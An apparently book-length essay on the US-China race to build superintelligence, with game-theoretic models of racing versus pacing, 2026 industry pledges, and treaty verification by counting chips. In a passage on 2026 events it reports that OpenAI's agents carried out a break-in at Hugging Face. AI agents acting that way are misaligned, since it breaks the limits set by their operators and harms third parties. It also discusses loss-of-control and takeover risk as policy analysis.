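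In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and claimed it had cost very little to train. Commentators called it a Sputnik moment, and American technology shares plunged. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that, according to later analysis, the model's performance was predictable from existing trends, and that the claimed cost is disputed. It recommends that any government project to build AGI spend heavily on finding out how far China has got, since a false belief in a close race could push the project's leaders into taking terrible risks.

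The comparison fails in one important way, because AI progress is harder to observe than missiles. Missiles sit in one place and satellites can count them, which is how the Americans corrected their mistake. Satellites can also count data centres, but they can't show what a company is training inside. As Rendall and colleagues note, even experts with full access to an AI system measure its abilities imprecisely. If the AI gap is also imagined, it may take much longer than four years to find that out.

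### What the American government wants

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its claim that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Most of the plan's measures aim to remove regulations, build data centres and power supplies faster, and sell American AI abroad. The administration also promised to support research on how to understand and control AI systems. A government could do all of this to win markets and military advantages without aiming at superintelligence.

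The previous administration took a similar view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios column whose writers recalled private conversations with President Biden's senior officials. Whatever those officials said in public about jobs or misinformation, they "basically said" in private that nothing mattered except keeping China from getting there first.

In September 2026, when calls for a slowdown were at their loudest, Trump insisted that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would keep leading. He played down the calls and said that a smart president was all it took to keep AI under control. By November he was talking about joint guardrails with Xi. It isn't clear how far we can rely on any of these remarks.

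His administration's actions have been less consistent than his statements. In December 2025 it agreed to let the American company Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the government was not always racing, since chips are what China most needs. But Washington has since tightened its controls, which weakens their point.

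In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed other things that didn't seem to fit a real race between states. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between the two countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the existing race as one between mostly American companies. OpenAI's history supports this, since the rival its founders feared in 2015 was Google. The American government looks more like an enthusiastic supporter of its companies than a competitor. But a government that removes obstacles for its companies still speeds up the race, and someone in Beijing may not care about the distinction.

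### What the Chinese government wants

China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets more precise targets, but for the use of AI. The government wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials who expected superintelligence to transform the world soon might have chosen other targets, although they might also not have announced them.

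China's spending on AI is large but does not look like a crash programme. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for the AI industry over five years, covering everything from chips to robots. A month later Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for computing over three years. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one year.

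Chips are China's biggest constraint. In 2026 its developers got nearly half of their computing power from remote rental and smuggled chips, which they would be unlikely to do if they could buy enough good ones at home. This is hard to reconcile with *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that chips would not be the biggest constraint. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance for the money, and he thought China could afford the difference. He expected electricity to matter more, and China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

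Some Chinese companies want superintelligence and say so. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that its obstacle was the American ban on chips, not money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a beginning and laid out a path from there to superintelligence. Tang Jie's retort to Musk in June 2026 suggested that he was in the race too. But Chinese companies want investors and customers as much as American ones do, and we can't infer from their leaders' ambitions what the state has decided.

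Outside analysts disagree about whether the Chinese state is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, found that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He saw no support for it in China's public statements or in what outsiders could learn about its spending. But the political scientist Graham Allison describes AI as the front line of the fiercest great-power rivalry in history. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to start racing once they "woke up" to AGI, and thought the United States should plan on it.

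There are some signs that China is starting to take superintelligence seriously. In 2025 the Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that they see what these researchers know as a matter of national security. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 shows that ideas about an intelligence explosion have reached the Communist Party's journal. The article was a warning, though, and a government that takes the danger seriously is a better partner for an agreement as well as a more alarming rival.

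On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI and some of its companies are pursuing superintelligence, but nobody outside China has shown that its government is trying to build it first. The government could start trying within months. It could also have started already without anyone noticing, although a secret project would need a great many chips, and China is short of them.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

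Aschenbrenner, who takes the dangers of superintelligence seriously, makes the strongest case for staying ahead. He gives three main reasons.

The first is safety. He expects an intelligence explosion to be extremely dangerous, and thinks developers may have to stop for six months in the middle of it or switch much of their computing power to alignment. A country two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would feel it had to rush.

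Aschenbrenner's next reason is domination. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth at least 20 years of ordinary progress, which is about the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He also thinks swarms of tiny drones and better sensors could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could fire them. A dictator with superintelligence would have police and soldiers that never disobeyed, so his rule might never end. Aschenbrenner says he fears this mainly because nobody knows which values are right and free societies can correct their mistakes, and less because American values are right.

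He also believes that only a clear winner could bring about an agreement. If a few months' lead could be decisive, either side could break a treaty, start a crash programme and win. He contrasts this with the arms treaties of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He proposes that once the United States is sure to win, it should offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and against the spread of the technology.

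Some people want to win simply because they think that the risk from AI itself is low and that delay is harmful. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill people was a category error. In the same essay, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". A few months later he argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths.

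About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would prevent even a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But with about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than that, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent every death, the threshold is about 0.7 points. The argument against delay therefore only works for someone who is confident either that the risk is tiny or that an extra year would do almost nothing to reduce it.

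### Is the lead long enough to spend?

A two-year lead might well help, but Chinese models are only about six months behind American ones. If the Americans stopped for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, as Aschenbrenner suggests they might have to, they would use up the whole lead. By his arithmetic, six months is worth at least five years of ordinary military progress, which is far less than the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War. He still thinks a lead of months could be decisive if the explosion were fast enough.

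Racing might not lengthen the lead either. Suppose that America is six months ahead, and that an American crash programme brings its superintelligence three months closer but frightens China into a programme that brings China's five months closer. The lead shrinks to four months, and both countries have less time to work on alignment. Export controls on chips slow the rival without speeding up anyone else. An official who wants a lead for the sake of safety should therefore prefer them to removing regulations at home, although China may see them as hostile too.

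Someone also has to decide to use the lead over China to work on alignment. If one American company stops to do this, the others can overtake it long before China does, so the lead gives them time only if they all stop together. Amodei was confident that he and Hassabis could work this out, but other companies would also have to agree, and the president wants no delay. It would be strange to race in order to make a pause possible when nobody has the authority or the wish to call one.

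Theft could erase the lead overnight. Aschenbrenner agrees, and wants much tighter security at AI companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, on which a company at the top level could keep out a determined government. They judge that AI companies have reached level two or three and could not get to the top within months. They also think advancing the frontier becomes harder than catching up with it, partly because rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs. On this view, a country only slightly ahead may not be able to dominate anybody.

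Their main safety argument is about time. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, so they learn less about how to control it at every level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become less useful, because there is little point in learning that a system is unsafe if nobody can stop. Even if AI were perfectly obedient, governments would still have to work out how to keep it from terrorists or how to reassure a frightened, nuclear-armed rival, and faster computers don't speed up legislation or diplomacy very much.

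This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that racing and safety go together, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner, who wants to go fast early so that he can go slowly later. Whether that makes sense depends on whether the late months are more useful than the early ones. They may be, since researchers will then have the dangerous systems in front of them and AI assistants to help. But the plan also requires people who have spent years racing to stop when they are closest to winning.

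On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan altogether because they expect the first serious error to be fatal, however long the lead is. If they are right, the fear of Chinese domination is also unfounded, since a Chinese superintelligence would not obey the Communist Party any more than an American one would obey Congress.

### What does the winner do next?

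Branwen asks people who want to race what they would do after winning. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year before China, and the Chinese leadership declares an emergency and sets out to copy or steal it. The Americans have a year in which they can do more or less anything. They could hack into every Chinese AI project, bomb data centres on the mainland, sell China the technology, or just enjoy rapid economic growth and wait for China to catch up. Branwen suspects that most people who want to win have not chosen any of these, and that a real government would put off the decision.

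The United States faced a similar choice in 1945. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb, which would at least have kept the American monopoly. As Branwen says, the United States was never going to do this, and its monopoly lasted four years.

Aschenbrenner does have a plan, which is to offer China a deal. He says it follows the path "we took with nukes", when countries got help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. But the treaty that set this up dates from 1968, after the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested weapons, and the Soviet Union helped to write it. The precedent is of two equal rivals agreeing to keep a weapon from everyone else, so it doesn't show that a leader can use a short monopoly to stop its main rival.

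China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that will soon be able to break it with impunity. If China refuses the deal, the Americans still have to choose from Branwen's list. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. The United States would have to deal with other countries too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

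Whether beating the rival would help is a harder question for people who want to win than for people who only want to avoid losing. A government might have no plan for victory and still prefer being ahead to being at someone else's mercy. But then it would have to admit that it is gaining a year or so of safety from its rival, and it should ask what it gives up to get that year.

### The trap in the assumptions

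Katzke and Futerman use the assumptions behind the case for racing to argue against it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They then argue that, under these assumptions, a country that races has to get past three dangers before it can benefit from winning.

To benefit from winning the race, the United States would first have to avoid a war. If China believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it was finished. Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because if China couldn't keep pace by stealing the technology, it would have more reason to bomb the project. Next, the United States would have to keep control of a system stronger than every army in the world. To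 get that far ahead of its competitors, the system would have to improve extremely quickly, which would leave very little time to make it safe. Finally, the few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, so a project meant to protect democracy from a foreign dictator could lead to dictatorship in the United States.

A government might still decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. If a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control, building carries a 10% risk of disaster and waiting carries a 20% risk, so a government that wants to survive would build.

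The sum leaves out the risk of war. If building also brings a chance w of an equally disastrous war before the system is finished, the total risk of building is w + 0.1(1 − w), which passes 20% when w is above about 11%. The sum also treats China's 20% chance of building as fixed. If American restraint made China more relaxed and that chance fell below 10%, waiting would be safer even with no risk of war.

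Like Grace, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that the other will. The numbers strongly favor their conclusion, because someone who thought a safe victory likely would put the lone racer's payoff much higher than 2.

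They say that the United States would have no motive to race unless China already knew what was at stake, but a government might want to finish before its rival finds out, which is close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. The risk of war is uncertain too. Rendall and colleagues think that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They worry more about a crisis that escalates out of control. Both sides would be unsure who was stronger, machines would be making more of the decisions, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway.

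Still, anyone who believes in a decisive advantage has to explain why the other side would do nothing while a rival acquired it. Aschenbrenner himself writes that the temptation to strike first will be tremendous, at least at the beginning.

### Nobody won the race for electricity

Scott Alexander doubts there is anything to win in most of the futures people imagine. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives electricity as an example. Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electric light. The same goes for cars and computers. A country two years behind in such a technology has a slightly worse version of it.

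Nuclear weapons were an exception, because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks that AI would resemble them only if it began to improve itself so quickly that China could turn a six-month lead into a vast technological advantage almost overnight. Alignment also looks most hopeless in that case, since nobody would have time to fix one version before the next appeared. So people who fear losing the race ought to be very worried about alignment too. He complains that many of those who want to race fear losing while also treating AI as a normal technology, which would give them no reason to fear it.

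The argument works against someone like Andreessen, who is relaxed about AI itself and alarmed about China, but less well against Aschenbrenner, who is worried about both. There are also many possibilities between electric light and starships overnight. AI could speed up weapons research over two or three years, which might be slow enough to correct mistakes but fast enough to upset the balance of power. Alexander was sceptical of runaway progress because computing power so often held research back, but Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be starting it.

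Alexander adds that even if someone won safely, he would not care very much who it was. He argues that Xi Jinping puts people in camps because he is afraid of revolt, and nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. There would also be so much wealth that any ruler who was not a sadist could let everyone live well. This argument is too comforting, because rulers have persecuted people for their religion or their tastes when those people were no threat to anyone. Many people who were rich and safe under a permanent ruler would also still mind being unable to remove him.

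### Facts and values

Most of these disputes are about facts, even if nobody can settle them yet. They include whether the Chinese government has decided to pursue superintelligence, whether American restraint would make China more likely to hold back, less likely, or make no difference, whether a six-month lead is enough to disarm a rival, and whether thieves can copy the leading model. Perhaps the most important question is whether an extra year of work would make superintelligence noticeably safer. Yudkowsky and Soares, Aschenbrenner, and Andreessen all give different answers.

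People who agreed about all of this could still disagree about racing, because they might differ on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship from 30% to 10%, but raises the chance of extinction from 5% to 15%. Racing then looks right only to someone who thinks such a dictatorship would be more than half as bad as extinction. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his view that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Some cold warriors had the opposite preference, saying they would rather be dead than Red.

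Age and family matter as well. An eighty-year-old has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of dying in the next year, so if she thought only of herself, she might accept a 3% risk of extinction to get a cure for ageing a year sooner. Her granddaughter should refuse, because she is much less likely to die during that year. Anyone who also cares about people not yet born has a much stronger reason to wait, since a delay would only postpone their benefits but extinction would mean they never lived.

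Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. Some of them, in Taiwan for example, have strong reasons to care which country builds superintelligence first. Many others might care more about how carefully the winner builds it, and neither government has asked them.

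## How could the racers stop together?

The alchemist's sister wanted a ban on every alchemist, her brother included, so that nobody would have to stay at home while a rival set off. Similarly, each AI developer could promise the others to hold back if they do too. Whether such a promise works depends on which game the developers are playing.

If the two developers in the payoff table face a 60% chance of disaster, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each, racing alone 0.8, and racing each other 0.5. Developer A announces that it will hold back as long as B does, and will race if B races. If B believes this, it is choosing between 1 and 0.5, so it holds back. A then has no reason to break its word, because racing alone would bring it only 0.8.

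If the chance of disaster is 30%, racing alone is worth 1.4, and if both race, each gets 0.88. B would still prefer the 1 it gets when both hold back, but it shouldn't believe A's promise to hold back, because once B has done so, A can get 1.4 by breaking the promise. A penalty could make the promise believable. It would have to be greater than 0.4 if B always caught cheating, and greater than 0.8 if B caught it half the time. Repeated dealings can also make the promise believable if B would notice cheating quickly.

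A developer can also write the condition into the pledge, as the windfall clause does, so that the pledge binds no one until every rival has signed. One holdout can then block the arrangement. Someone also has to decide when the condition is met, and Anthropic decides this for the conditional commitments in its own policy.

### What an agreement needs

| | In an assurance game | In a prisoner's dilemma |
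|---|---|---|
| Shared belief in the danger | Each side thinks racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, and knows the other thinks so too | Each side thinks a race is worse than mutual restraint |
| Verification | Enough to calm suspicion | Enough to catch a cheat before the gain is secure |
| Penalty for cheating | None beyond a return to racing | Larger than the gain, allowing for cheats who escape |
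| Few parties | Each extra party is one more that might panic | Each extra party is one more to watch and punish |

Developers disagree about the odds of disaster, so they may not know which column describes their situation, and different developers may be in different columns. An agreement strong enough for a prisoner's dilemma would hold in either case, but it would need more intrusive inspections, which some governments would refuse.

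### Two firms that can change speed at any time

Each developer in the payoff table chooses once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than one, so a firm at full speed outpaces it. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays within the level that safety research has made safe. Beyond that level, disaster can strike at any time, and the risk may grow as the firm moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

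Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader goes a chosen distance (possibly zero) beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Once both firms are level with each other and with safety research, they move forward together at speed g.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because each firm's progress hurts the other. Pacing together is better only if the effective hazard is larger than that. Fudenberg and Koh use this term for a constant rate that sums up the dangers of a race that starts at the safe level. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth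 by slowing down, because its own progress slows while its rival's still hurts it. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| In between | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The middle row resembles an assurance game. At a hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so pacing together would leave both 16% better off. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that keeps racing gets 0.340. That is only about 1.5% less than it would get by racing, but the difference is enough to keep it racing.

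Faster safety research makes pacing easier but doesn't rule out a race. Suppose the risk rises in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety. When safety research speeds up, a firm gains less by racing, but racing also becomes less dangerous because the firm's AI pulls ahead of safety more slowly. As g approaches one, meaning safety research is almost as fast as development, the gain and the danger shrink in the same proportion, so a firm that expects its rival to race may still want to race too. With the α and β in the table and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium at g = ½ unless each unit of distance adds more than about 7.5 to the risk. As g approaches one, this threshold falls only to 4.

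Pacing also has to start early enough. If AI is already far beyond the safe level, waiting for safety research to catch up takes so long that both firms race even when they are following the pacing pattern.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race for some time before its rival found out, and it would keep the lead it had built up. Firms have to catch cheating sooner if they believe AI is less dangerous. If the risk is a constant 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety, they can sustain pacing as long as they discover cheating within 0.61 units of time, but if the risk is 0.6, they have to discover it within 0.09 units. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help uncover cheating sooner.

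The firms in this model care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. But the model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the safe level is, which is too optimistic.

### Nobody knows where the danger starts

In "Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty" (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people behave when they know that a dangerous threshold exists but not where it is. Students in groups of ten could each buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 and the rest at €1. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The players could first propose a target and pledge contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

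Most groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips reached it. If the pool stands at 149, one more chip costs its buyer €1 and saves him €15, so each player has good reason to do his part if the others do theirs. Groups that knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20 also did well.

For other groups, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also pays him €0.05, so he gets €0.20 for his €1. The ten players together would gain €2 from the same chip, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma again, and cooperation collapsed.

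In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the threshold could fall. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow, but almost never when it was wide. With the first experiment's payoffs, buying another €1 chip is in a player's own interest only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide.

Nobody knows at what capability AI becomes dangerous, and the range of serious guesses is very wide. That makes voluntary restraint less likely, because each developer can tell itself that one more step will probably be safe. But the students stood to lose only €15. If the loss had been €150, an extra chip would have been worth €1.55 to its buyer even with the widest range, so buying it would have made sense. Developers who think they could die in the disaster have much more reason for restraint than the students had.

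Developers could also agree to stop at a visible line well short of the danger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, uses tests for dangerous capabilities as the line. If a developer's model fails a test, the developer pauses and tells the others, who pause similar work too. They resume once they have adequate precautions. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that AGI labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under such a scheme, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might have stopped work at every frontier developer instead of leaving each to decide for itself whether to stop.

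### The promises of 2026

Employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the break-in. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Almost 1,400 people eventually signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

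The statement's signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, but none of them promised to do so. OpenAI endorsed it in similar terms, saying that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which a letter with no penalties can do very little. Such a letter can do more in an assurance game, because a developer that learns its rivals' chief scientists are worried too has more reason to expect that those rivals would hold back. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he had signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate.

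On 4 September, state lawmakers who had led the passage of three AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they said coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Eight days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce it. He proposed three steps:

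- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with checks on compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not suppress a finding for being unfavourable. Infobae complained that this lets others watch Anthropic without slowing it down. That is true, but a conditional promise can work only if others can check it, so this is a sensible place to begin.

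The second step may conflict with competition law, since rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Amodei wanted the government to grant an exemption. For the third step, he suggested a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He compared this limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and described it as just on the edge of what is possible.

The other chief executives answered quickly. Altman agreed that developers need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. A day later he added that companies need not wait for an exemption or a law before starting work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path but the details still needed work, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*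 reported. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was the only commitment in these replies, and none of the three committed to slowing down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. But this is a better argument for having someone else set the limits than for having no limits. In May, Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, had made a related point in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He said that AI companies sometimes sound as if they want regulation, but that their lobbying suggests they are trying hard to avoid it.

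On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could also discuss pacing at those meetings.

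The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. It also quotes Zuckerberg, who called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. He was praising each company's control of its own models, which a company can maintain without slowing down.

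The two governments have agreed on less than the companies have. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and planned a further exchange by November. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Trump spoke of joint guardrails the next day. It isn't clear whether officials also held the planned exchange, or what the guardrails would be.

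The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect an American monopoly, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such controls make it harder to convince Beijing that the United States is offering to hold back too.

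In his follow-up essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on full self-improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also described a way to raise standards without any agreement. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi liked this but objected that Anthropic, by staying in front, also draws other companies into racing to superintelligence.

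In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement will be necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This could work well in an assurance game, since a visible pause is better evidence of intentions than a speech, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would use the time to catch up.

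| 2026 | Step | Who has promised what |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees' statement | Nobody has promised anything |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay and Altman's reply | Anthropic and OpenAI will admit outside evaluators |
| September | Trump and Xi in Washington | The two governments will set up an incident hotline |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies will run controls and audits |
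| 20 November | Trump's "joint guardrails" | Terms unclear |
| 30 November | Amodei's principles for legislation | Nothing is binding unless legislators act |

None of these steps limits how fast anyone may develop AI, and none sets a penalty for breaking a promise.

### A treaty without inspectors, and one with a trade ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly an agreement without inspections can fail. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, which took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

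The Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme in the years after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran much of it. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the programme continued. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

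Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had been convinced the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991. Inspections in the 1970s might have exposed the Soviet programme, but also reassured some Soviet officials. But the temptation to cheat would be much greater with superintelligence than with anthrax, which is hard to use on a battlefield and can kill the people who make it.

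The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has worked far better. It was a conditional commitment that could take effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so the more countries joined, the more trade a country lost by staying out. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries switch to substitutes. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

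Cheating on the Montreal Protocol leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. No instrument can detect AI training from across an ocean in this way.

The ozone problem was easier in other ways too. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting use of the chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country did the same, so the United States, the biggest consumer, was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody sells a substitute for superintelligence, although more limited AI systems could provide some of the same benefits. The protocol's trade rules are easier to copy for AI, because only a few companies make the most advanced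 AI chips and the machines that produce them.

### Counting the chips

Chips are central to the draft agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training any AI with more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would be legal under supervision, and people could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

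Members would have to register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the limit, so smaller groups pose little threat. Ten thousand hidden chips would need only three days, but they would draw about 14 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes, and require a building and cooling system that could handle that much power.

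Inspectors could start at the few factories that can make such chips and follow new chips to registered data centres. Finding chips already sold would take sales records, satellite images, electricity data, spies and whistleblowers. At registered sites, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. They could compare the operator's logs with the chips' power use, or rerun a sample of the calculations to see whether the results match. Limiting the connections between chips would make it harder to use them together for a large training run.

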